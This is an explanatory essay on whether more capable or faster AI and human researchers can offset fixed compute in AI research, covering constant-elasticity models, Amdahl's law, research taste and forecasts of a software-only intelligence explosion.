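# Can better and faster researchers make up for limited compute in AI research?

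## How researchers and compute combine in AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has two main inputs, cognitive labour and compute. Cognitive labour is the thinking and coding that people, and increasingly AI systems, do to propose ideas, build experiments and interpret results. Compute, short for computing power, is the supply of specialised chips that run the experiments. Experiment compute is the share used to test ideas rather than to train or serve a company's main model.

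Researchers and compute together produce algorithmic progress, an improvement in what a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of compute. If a new method reaches the same result on half the chips, it doubles the developer's effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms).

Research labour may soon grow much faster than compute. A company whose AI systems can do research could add many researchers by running more copies, though these would use some of its compute, while new chips and data centres arrive slowly. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which AI improves AI algorithms at an accelerating pace on a fixed amount of hardware. The obvious objection is that testing ideas requires compute. The strength of that objection depends on how labour and compute combine.

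### One idea, from a small test to a trillion parameters

An optimiser is the rule by which a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers it learns, during training. For years the standard optimiser for language models was Adam or its variant AdamW. In 2024 Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced Muon, which treats a block of parameters as a matrix and evens out each update so that learning does not concentrate in a few dominant directions. They tested it in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of 124 million parameters as efficiently as possible. A run of that size takes minutes, so the pace of progress depends mostly on how quickly people can think of and code the next variant.

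*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as a team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI used larger models and more training text. The team trained an 800-million-parameter model with AdamW, with Muon as published, and with Muon plus weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Plain Muon learned faster at first, but some of the parameters grew too large. The version with weight decay ended with a lower error than the other two. The team also proved that the size of Muon's updates depends on the shape of the matrix, and rescaled the updates to compensate. With both changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the training compute, which nearly doubles effective compute for training. The team then trained a 16-billion-parameter model with this version of Muon.

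The next increase in scale exposed a new problem. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that in a trial with 53 billion parameters, attention logits, the scores that set how strongly one word influences another, passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. One existing remedy let the underlying numbers grow too large before it acted, and another did not fit the model's architecture. The researchers devised their own, which scales down the responsible weights whenever a score crosses a threshold. They then trained the full model, with about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads), and the training error never spiked. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has since used the earlier repairs in its V4 model, according to *MeqMuon* (2026).

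Kimi K2 is more than 8,000 times the size of the speedrun model, and two problems with Muon appeared only when it was used in larger runs along the way. This supports the view that compute is the limit. But progress also depended on a proof and on researchers' judgement that the known remedies would fail, and a better researcher might have predicted the growing weights from the small runs. Muon is also a successful case, so its history leaves out the compute that went into optimisers nobody uses.

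### Where people wait and where machines wait

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. They described a loop of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it, analysing the result and starting again. Six stressed that planning and hypotheses are extremely important to a project, although they take little dedicated time. All eight called engineering and debugging time-consuming, and one thought debugging might take 70% of coding time. During that work, the project has nothing new to run, so its compute sits idle until the researchers finish.

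In large-scale work, planned experiments wait for compute. One of Owen's interviewees kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments with a timetable for each, and another described "babysitting training runs", which means watching for faults in a job that may run for a long time. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them. Owen's eight interviewees are too few to give reliable proportions, and coding tools have improved so much since 2024 that researchers will now divide their time differently, though they still follow the same research loop.

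Inside a company, many such loops share one pool of chips. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month in which most of the compute goes into a big training run. Several teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with tiny warm-up runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that work in the small runs are tested in larger ones and eventually used in the big run. While one team writes code, another team's experiment runs on the chips.

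Chips are therefore rarely idle, which makes a shortage of good labour hard to see. The shortage shows up in the experiments the chips run, such as one with a bug or one whose result nobody needed.

The same sketch shows why speeding up coding does not speed up research by the same factor. Suppose a project needs five days of coding and five days of waiting for runs. Coding a hundred times faster cuts the ten days to just over five, which does not quite double the pace. Teams can do better by rearranging their work to take advantage of faster coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a hundredfold speed-up in coding and guess that research overall would go about five times faster.

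That five is a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs under one condition than under a stated baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland's baseline is the same company without AI assistance, so a multiplier of 5 means that one week with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it. It does not mean that the resulting models are five times as capable.

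### More workers, faster workers, better workers

"More labour" can mean three different things, and they run into different limits.

The simplest way to increase research labour is to add researchers. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team that does the same work as the first adds no new ideas. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that extra researchers help only to the extent that somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. The shortfall from proportional growth in output is the parallelisation penalty. If output grew with the square root of headcount, for instance, doubling the staff would raise output by 41%, and a hundred times the staff would raise it tenfold.

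A researcher who thinks ten times as fast can do ten rounds of reasoning in the time a colleague needs for one, each building on the last, without having to coordinate with anyone. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore count a company's serial time separately from the number of its staff in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. But faster thinking does not shorten a training run. Trammell notes that some computations in a run must wait for earlier ones, so adding chips allows more runs in parallel but does not shorten each run proportionally. The five researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck even with thirty copies of every employee, each thinking thirty times as fast.

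Researcher quality is how much progress a worker makes at a given speed and with a given amount of compute. A large part of it is research taste, which AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group of Kokotajlo and Lifland, describes as skill in setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* says that researchers can never run as many experiments as they want, and that some staff at the big companies are known for picking the ones that pay off, though even they succeed only some of the time.

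Software agents that do research can be fast but lack taste. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had coding agents work on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun in which entrants may change only the optimiser and its settings. The agent Codex never stopped, but it could spend hours working on the same group of settings, and more hours spent that way add little.

In practice, the three changes are hard to tell apart. A researcher who avoids a dead end also finishes sooner, which looks like speed from the outside. A new generation of AI researchers could well be more numerous, faster and better at once.

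### The constant-elasticity formula

Economists call two inputs complements when each is of little use without the other, as with lorries and drivers, and substitutes when one can readily do the other's job. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which users shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) uses this measure in a model of labour markets in developing countries. In the model, cheaper AI raises the demand for workers if AI and workers are complements and lowers it if they are substitutes.

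The usual way to build this into a model is the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Forethought applies the CES production function to AI research, where Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute, L is cognitive labour and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the two are complements.

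If today's compute and labour are each set to 1, today's pace is also 1. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, the elasticity of substitution is about 0.7, roughly what economists have estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If labour grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, the labour term becomes 10 to the power −0.4, or about 0.40. Averaging that with compute's 1 gives 0.70, and raising 0.70 to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives a pace of about 2.4. A hundred times the labour gives a pace of about 3.9. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches 0.5 to the power −2.5, or about 5.7. This is the compute ceiling, the fastest pace possible in the model while compute stays fixed.

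The ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ, much more so than the gain from a modest increase in labour:

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |

Whether ρ is −0.4 or −0.1 makes little difference to the predicted effect of ten times the labour, but it changes the predicted effect of unlimited labour by a factor of 180. Evidence from ordinary changes in staffing can therefore do little to show which value is right.

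Forethought keeps α at 0.5 and treats it as the less important parameter, but it has a large effect on the ceiling. When compute is 1, the ceiling equals α^(1/ρ), so with ρ at −0.4 it is about 20 if α is 0.3 and only 2.4 if α is 0.7. At the starting point, 1% more labour raises the pace of research by (1−α)%. Setting α at 0.5 therefore assumes that companies today gain as much from a little more labour as from the same percentage of extra compute. If labour is currently the scarcer input, α is below 0.5 and research can speed up more than the standard example suggests.

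A fixed supply of researchers also limits the gains from adding compute. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, giving today's researchers unlimited compute would likewise raise the pace of research only 5.7 times.

### Where quality enters the formula

The formula does not distinguish brilliant researchers from average ones. Modeling better researchers requires deciding where in the formula to put quality, q, and much of the dispute over compute limits is about that decision.

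Researcher quality, q, can be modelled as extra labour by replacing L with qL. A researcher of quality 10 then counts as ten ordinary ones. This suits an engineer who writes and debugs code ten times as fast as usual but whose experiments are no more informative than anyone else's. Raising quality in this sense does not raise the ceiling that limited compute sets on research output.

Quality can instead increase the knowledge that each unit of compute yields, so that qK replaces K. For example, a good researcher might settle a question with a well-designed small test instead of a large one, or catch a mistake before it ruins a run. Higher quality then raises the ceiling set by a fixed amount of compute.

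Finally, quality can multiply all of Y. Choosing a better question makes both coding time and chip time more valuable, so the pace of research and its ceiling both rise in proportion to quality.

With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4 as before, a tenfold rise in quality has these effects:

| Quality acts on | Pace, same number of workers | Pace, ten times the workers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
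| Compute | 2.4 | 10 | 57 |
| Whole output | 10 | 24 | 57 |

The labour and compute versions give the same answer when the number of workers is constant. They differ only when labour also grows, as it would if AI systems took over research.

Real researchers presumably do some of all three. The Moonshot team's debugging was ordinary labour, while the proof about update sizes arguably saved experiments. Modellers, however, have to choose how to represent ability. Forethought's account of the ceiling treats it as more labour, so the maximum pace holds however clever or quick the added researchers are. The same note later argues for a ρ closer to zero, partly because the economic estimates are based on headcount and leave out ability. AI Futures instead treats taste as the value that a project gets from each experiment, a multiplier on the experiments that labour and compute jointly allow. In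 its model, better coding matters less and less as experiment compute runs short, but in the fastest scenarios improving taste can by itself keep progress accelerating.

It is hard to tell from data on companies' spending which of these versions is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity for AI companies, but it assumes that all labour is of equal quality, and its two ways of counting compute give opposite answers.

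## The view that compute limits progress however good the researchers are

Some forecasters think that fixed compute would limit progress even if the researchers were superb. In the constant-elasticity formula, they count ability as extra labour, which doesn't raise the limit set by compute. The AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed also expected a compute bottleneck.

### Machine learning as an experimental science

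Supporters of this view start by observing that nobody can reliably deduce which changes will improve a large neural network. Forethought, which argues against the view, summarises it as "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works."

Sceptics accept that good researchers waste fewer experiments. But researchers can remove this waste only once, and ideas get harder to find as the easy improvements run out. Suppose half of a company's experiments teach it nothing. Perfect judgement would double the number of useful experiments, and so double the pace of progress. But if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 50% more useful experiments than the one before, then after two doublings the company will progress more slowly than it did before its researchers improved, even though their judgement is still perfect.

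The result depends heavily on how many experiments are wasted. If 99% of experiments teach the company nothing, perfect judgement makes its research a hundred times faster, and rising difficulty cancels that speedup only after efficiency has doubled twelve times, a 4,000-fold gain. Much of the disagreement over compute is about where AI research lies between these two cases.

Experiments also take time. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, imagine an unlimited number of copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Even they could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish, and some discoveries build on earlier ones. These limits rule out infinitely fast progress, but not progress at ten or even a hundred times today's pace.

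### The argument from other industries

Sceptics have used economics to quantify the limit, and the best-known attempt is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had earlier estimated about a 50% chance that AI research could accelerate itself without new hardware if researchers' effort were the only input. It now thinks that assumption is probably wrong, because research also needs data from experiments. If thinking and experiments are complements, an acceleration driven by thinking lasts only until the company runs short of compute.

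How soon that happens depends on the elasticity of substitution. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research, so it cites Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, Epoch AI expects a software-only acceleration to "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement".

Epoch AI does not show the calculation behind that phrase. Forethought tries to reconstruct it from the compute ceiling, which is about 5.7 times today's pace at this elasticity. But a ceiling on the pace of progress does not limit total progress. If a company now triples its algorithmic efficiency every year, progress at 5.7 times that pace would multiply it about 500-fold a year, for as long as the company could sustain it.

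A better explanation may be that extra labour loses much of its value long before the pace reaches the ceiling. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of about 0.7, the gain from 1% more labour falls from 0.5% at first to 0.28% after a tenfold increase in labour and 0.14% after a hundredfold increase. Meanwhile, ideas keep getting harder to find, and the acceleration stalls when the gain from more AI researchers no longer offsets this.

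Ho and Whitfill show that fixed compute can stop a self-sustaining acceleration even if there is no ceiling on progress. They measure how many times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. Acceleration can sustain itself only if that number is above 1. Using published papers as a proxy for research input, they obtain central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, though the ranges include values below 1. They then assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute, and give compute two thirds of the weight, a guess based on how AI companies divide their research spending. Under these assumptions, doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises research input by only 26%, which cuts the estimates to a third of their former size and puts them all below 1. More researchers would still speed up progress,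 but the gains would shrink from one round to the next.

That calculation concerns the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill point out that there is very little data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart contributes as much as two researchers, and they think the returns to intelligence could be extremely high.

Epoch AI notes that, among the areas of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each at about three to four times a year. This fits the view that experiments matter, but AI also attracted a lot of money and talent over the same years, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this evidence cannot show how strongly the inputs complement each other. It adds that programmers have automated much of their own work, through software libraries and more recently AI tools, without any explosion in research. It wrote this in early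 2025, when AI tools could do far less of a researcher's job.

The elasticity of 0.7 is weaker evidence than its precision suggests, because it describes factories, where a clever worker has little scope to get ten times as much from the same machine. The dispute is over whether a clever researcher can do that with the same cluster of chips. Epoch AI itself says it cannot rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research, though it considers a software-only acceleration unlikely by default.

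### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has studied bottlenecks in research rather than in manufacturing. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he asks how much progress speeds up when machines become far more intelligent. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", borrowing a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

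Jones treats research as a set of tasks and progress as an average of what researchers and machines achieve on each. In an ordinary average, one brilliant result can make up for several poor ones, but in a harmonic mean the poor results dominate. If two equally important tasks both start with a productivity of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

Suppose that machines account for a third of research spending, and that progress follows the harmonic mean. If the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. If AI does only half of the machines' work, and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators does the rest, infinitely intelligent AI makes progress only 1.44 times as fast.

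In the first example, the bottleneck is people, who still do everything the machines cannot, so these figures support the compute view less strongly than they seem to. The limit rises steeply as AI takes over human tasks. In the same model, infinitely capable AI that does a quarter of the human work raises the pace at most fourfold, while AI that does 90% of it can raise the pace 225 times. Jones concludes that how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. Such a bottleneck limits how much AI can speed up AI research only if AI remains unable to do some essential part of the work, such as running experiments.

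According to Jones, superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where much of the work is running experiments. AI research resembles both kinds of field, because it produces software but researchers have to train models to learn whether that software is any good.

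Jones also draws on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The median result corresponds to the harmonic mean, or an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If that applied to labour and compute in AI research, and compute had two thirds of the weight, unlimited labour would speed up progress by only 50%. But the study relied on differences between the people on a project, not differences in equipment, so it provides little evidence about the effect of improving researchers without improving their equipment.

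His other evidence is historical. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. The example shows that a huge gain at one task can do little for a whole field. Better researchers, however, would improve most of the thinking in a project at once, from choosing the question to interpreting the results.

### Amdahl's law

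The harmonic mean appears in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. Under this law, the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole job can go. In AI research, waiting for experiments to run limits the gain from faster coding in the same way.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman (2025) used Amdahl's law to dispute Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, in the AI 2027 scenario, that the progress multiplier will eventually reach 2,000. He argued that AI research involves far more than designing and running experiments. Staff also collect and clean data, write tests for models and manage long training runs, and AI would have to speed up practically all of this work to produce so large a multiplier. In the comments he gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI hardly helped with ten of them, at least 1% of the work would go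 hardly any faster, and progress could speed up at most about a hundredfold.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the forecast defines its milestones by the AI's weakest relevant skill, so a "superhuman AI researcher" must match or beat the best people at every research task, including the ten awkward ones. Even if it were no better than people at those ten, it would do them thirty times as fast, which would raise Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000.

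Greenblatt also compared AI research with pure mathematics, which involves many different kinds of work too. If someone made a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians and ran them all at a thousand times human speed, he would expect mathematics to advance more than a thousand times faster. Having many kinds of tasks is therefore not enough to limit the pace. For the objection to hold, progress must depend on something that faster thinking cannot speed up, and in AI research the obvious candidate is compute.

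In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the objection in its original form. He said he might instead expect AI to take longer to reach such demanding milestones. He still doubted that a company could reach the highest multipliers with nearly fixed compute and data. By then the disagreement had narrowed to whether superhuman taste could make the same compute more than a hundred times as useful, which Greenblatt thought possible.

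### Large experiments as the scarce input

Better algorithms weaken the simple version of the compute argument. A method that doubles effective compute lets a company run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips, and those experiments can lead to further progress.

Sceptics can answer that the important experiments are near-frontier ones, close in size to the largest training runs of their time. If each uses 1% of a company's compute, the company can run a hundred at once. Better algorithms make the model in each experiment more capable, but they don't increase the number of experiments, because each still uses 1% of the compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* finds that labour and compute are substitutes in its basic model, which uses total compute, but complements when near-frontier experiments replace total compute.

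This version also fits the past better. In the discussion under its note, Forethought accepts that the ratio of labour to compute has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which is hard to reconcile with strong complementarity. The number of near-frontier experiments has changed much less than total compute, so this history is weaker evidence against a limit set by the number of those experiments.

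Large experiments matter because results from small models can mislead in both directions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods look useless until models are large enough. Training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, because it would rarely have reached a correct answer for the training to reward.

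In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago studied how common such methods are by tracing design changes through several families of language models. They called a method compute-dependent if it helped only at large scale, and compute-independent if it also helped small models. Multi-query attention, for example, saves memory. It seemed to offer little when researchers first tested it in 2019, because their models were small and had memory to spare, but it became important as models grew.

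The team also tested some of the methods on a 165-million-parameter model, where three compute-independent methods together cut the compute needed to reach a given training error by a factor of about 3.5. Drawing on the literature, Josephson estimates that the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gave a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and thinks compute-dependent methods may account for about 99% of all gains so far.

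That percentage rests on very few cases, because nearly every compute-dependent method the team found was the Transformer or a method derived from it. The team ran its own tests at one small size and relied on the literature to judge what happens at larger ones. It also left out the later stages of training, in which researchers often run many experiments on smaller models.

The Transformer's advantage was also visible in small tests. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing a modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network, at different amounts of training compute. With 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, a tiny amount by current standards, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With thirty times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. A researcher who saw both results could have guessed that the gap would keep widening, but not by how much.

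Forethought's broader reply is that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, with no sign that algorithmic progress has slowed. They have become scarcer because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If total compute grows tenfold while the largest run grows thirtyfold, for instance, researchers can run only a third as many experiments at 1% of the largest size. If these experiments were the limit, progress should have slowed. Researchers instead seem to have learned what they needed from experiments that were smaller and smaller relative to the frontier.

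Josephson objects that these experiments became smaller only relative to the largest training runs. A "small" test at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more compute than researchers had for such tests a few years ago, and that may be enough to show which methods will work at full size. The past decade therefore shows that researchers can manage with a falling share of a growing supply of compute, which is easier than managing with a fixed supply. But a company with fixed compute cannot keep enlarging its main training run, so its tests would stop shrinking relative to that run.

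A more damaging answer is that growth in compute may have produced much of the progress that Forethought points to. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. Yet if algorithms improve tenfold a year, as the newsletter's author guesses, the later model should use compute about a million times as efficiently. This may be partly explained by the Transformer's advantage over older methods increasing with scale. A company that trained a larger Transformer would then record a larger efficiency gain, even if its researchers had no new ideas.

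If the trend in the LSTM comparison continued up to 10²³ operations, the total gain would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of it would come from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. On this reading, measured progress kept up because compute kept growing. If compute were fixed, progress from that source would stop, and researchers would have to replace it with new discoveries.

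The evidence for this reading is suggestive but thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the larger figure relies on extrapolating the trend across five orders of magnitude. They also imply progress of only 2.23 times a year, well below the author's guess of ten. The author thinks better data probably explains why models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. If researchers can keep improving data without large training runs, a shortage of near-frontier experiments would slow only part of their progress. The author came to think a software-only explosion less likely, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year at about 15%.

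### Taste has to come from somewhere

Good judgement is the natural way to cope with a shortage of large experiments. But researchers acquire judgement largely by seeing how experiments turn out, so a company short of compute may also struggle to improve its researchers' judgement.

Taste also goes out of date. Someone who learned what makes small language models train well has to relearn a good deal when the field turns to models that act as agents. Suppose a team sees E experiments a month, gains s units of taste from each, and loses a fraction w of its taste T every month. Its taste changes by sE − wT a month and settles at sE/w. If E is fixed, the team can improve its taste only by learning more from each experiment or making what it learns last longer. Hiring more people to watch the same experiments does not help much.

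Faster progress could make researchers' taste go out of date sooner, because it moves the field away from what they know. Suppose the pace of progress is taste times the number of experiments (T × E), and the rate at which taste wears away (w) rises in proportion to that pace. Taste then settles at a level proportional to the square root of what a team learns from each experiment (s). A team that learns four times as much from each experiment ends up with only twice the taste and makes progress only twice as fast. These formulas illustrate the argument and are not based on measurements, but they show how a fixed number of experiments could limit researchers' judgement as well as their output.

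A very fast thinker might instead reason its way to good experiments, for example by coming up with many proposals and picking the best. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. Each tenfold increase in proposals adds less than the last, even if the researcher always recognises the best one, which takes taste. Real researchers do better than this by building on their earlier ideas, though it is unclear by how much.

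The argument is weaker if research taste carries over between areas. In a comment quoted in Newman's follow-up, Eli Lifland calls research taste "relatively domain-general", though he agrees that expertise helps. Some habits seem to apply across areas, such as planning a test so that either result would be informative. Knowing which results are surprising depends more on the field, and scientists who change fields usually need time before they contribute much. An AI system that could learn a new area from a few examples would need little extra compute to do so.

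AI systems might also learn from experiments that other people have already run. A researcher at a large company sees only a small part of the work done there. If that part is 1%, a system that learned from all the company's records would have a hundred times the researcher's experience without any new runs, and every copy of the system could share each new result. In the formula, this raises s while E stays the same.

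However, researchers seldom record every hunch or their reason for dropping an idea, and people generally learn more from doing research than from reading about it. Machine-learning systems have also tended to need many more examples than people do, although larger models may be narrowing that gap. Old records also become outdated, so a company would still need new experiments to keep its systems' taste current. But today's researchers see so few of their colleagues' results that they probably learn much less than they could from a fixed number of experiments.

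## The view that better and faster researchers get more from the same compute

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, accepts that AI research needs experiments. But he thinks much more capable researchers would find many ways to learn more from the same chips, so compute would probably not hold them back until progress was already very fast.

### Why estimates from other industries may mislead

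The economic estimates of ρ that Davidson has heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the compute ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Economists get these figures by looking at how output changes when firms employ more or fewer workers for each machine. The workers in these data do not become cleverer or think faster. Davidson expects ability and speed to matter far more in research than on a production line, and expects compute to limit their benefits less than it limits the benefit of extra staff.

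Much of Davidson's argument depends on this step, but little data supports it. He cites a small survey in which AI researchers expected a large gain from better colleagues. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) decline to choose any formula for how human researchers, AI systems and experiment compute combine, because they have "a poor understanding" of the returns to intelligence.

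The economic data also cover only small changes in the ratio of labour to capital. Davidson says this ratio often varies only about twofold in these studies, while automated research could raise the ratio of labour to compute a thousandfold or more. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour raises the pace by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if ρ is 0. That difference is too small for such data to determine ρ. This weakens the case for the sceptics' figure but doesn't support a higher one.

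Studies of longer periods do tend to find values closer to zero. Davidson borrows an explanation from Chad Jones (not the Benjamin Jones who studied bottlenecks in research). Firms that suddenly have many more workers cannot use them well with their existing methods, but over the years they invent methods that suit the new mix. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very fast could reorganise their work in days or weeks. But they would still have to find out which new methods worked, which might use some of the scarce compute.

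Davidson's remaining arguments are about AI research itself. Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, which helps unless the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones. A company could also improve its AI by extrapolating from small experiments, designing much better ones, having its models generate their own training data, or improving the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The constant-elasticity formula treats research as limited by its weakest part. He thinks the strongest part may matter more, because a company needs only one route that avoids the compute limit.

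That holds if each route is sufficient by itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where it fails, in which a model depends on two processes and the total compute is the sum of what each needs. As in Amdahl's law, reducing one process's compute to zero still leaves all the compute the other needs.

Davidson also thinks the ceilings implied by the economic estimates are too low. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited skilled labour, such as optimising every part of their software. He also points out that AI researchers can run smaller experiments, while a washing-machine factory has no similar option. But the two sides disagree about how much such labour could achieve, and Davidson says that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

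Within Davidson's preferred range for ρ, limited compute would slow research but not stop it early. A thousand times the labour would make research about 32 times faster if ρ is 0 and about 10 times faster if it is −0.2. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a similar event a 15% chance, which is within his range, so the two sides are closer on the forecast than their arguments suggest.

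### Ways to save compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate the savings for two imagined AI systems. The first codes as well as a company's best engineer, does each task thirty times as fast, and has thirty copies for every human researcher. The second does all research work at that level. The table shows how many times faster they guess each change would make research. The factors in the last column apply on top of those in the middle one.

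| Change | AI as good as the best coders | Further gain from AI as good as the best researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the best project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Fewer bugs and early stopping | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Better taste from more thought | – | 2 to 8 |
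| Better taste from abler thought | – | 1.5 to 5 |
| Less diversity of outlook | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |

Companies now divide their chips among several projects, partly because a single team could not keep them all busy. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine giving all the chips to a team that normally has 20% of them. Today the team might work only 1.5 times as fast, because it would still spend much of its time writing code. That figure fits a team that spends about 40% of its time waiting for runs. If coding took almost no time, the team could work about five times as fast. This assumes that a run speeds up in proportion to its chips, but usually the speedup is smaller. The other projects also have to wait, so the company gains only if the favoured project is worth more than the ones it delays, or if its results help the company decide what to do next.

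Bugs and badly timed runs waste compute more directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that even medium-sized experiments at the leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. AI engineers could check the code before each run, notice faults as they arise and end a run once its outcome is clear. But as the sceptics say, a company can remove such waste only once. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that if the low-level code that runs on the chips is now 50% efficient, engineers can at most double its efficiency.

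Smaller experiments leave more room for improvement. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set a software agent to improve the training of a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, in runs of about five minutes on a single chip. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* recounts that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Few people would have had the patience to try 700 changes by hand, so the extra labour did get more out of that chip. But the successful changes were things like adjusted settings, and Karpathy said they were not yet groundbreaking research.

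Small tests are less useful if the results do not carry over to large models. One reply in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* suggests avoiding this problem by aiming for a smaller final model. If a company planned its main training run with a thousandth of the compute it might otherwise use, it could run many experiments close to that size. The reply estimates that this would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the normal pace. If research then went ten times as fast, the company would make that up in about five months. The plan would fail if some important methods worked only in models larger than the one the company had chosen.

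A well-designed experiment can also test several things at once. If a team tests seven changes to a training method separately against a common baseline, with four runs of each version, it needs 32 runs. A long-established statistical method needs only eight. Each run combines the changes differently, so that each change is present in four of the runs, and the team learns its effect just as precisely. The method assumes that the changes do not alter one another's effects. Changes to neural networks often do, which may be why Kokotajlo and Lifland expect only a small gain from it.

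The last row of the table is a loss because copies of one AI system share the same blind spots, so a stuck copy cannot get help from a colleague who thinks differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland are very unsure how much this would matter.

Multiplying the factors for the coding system gives a speed-up of about 5.8, which they rounded down to 5. Including the factors for the research system brings the total to about 400. They thought this was too high and based their forecast mainly on other methods.

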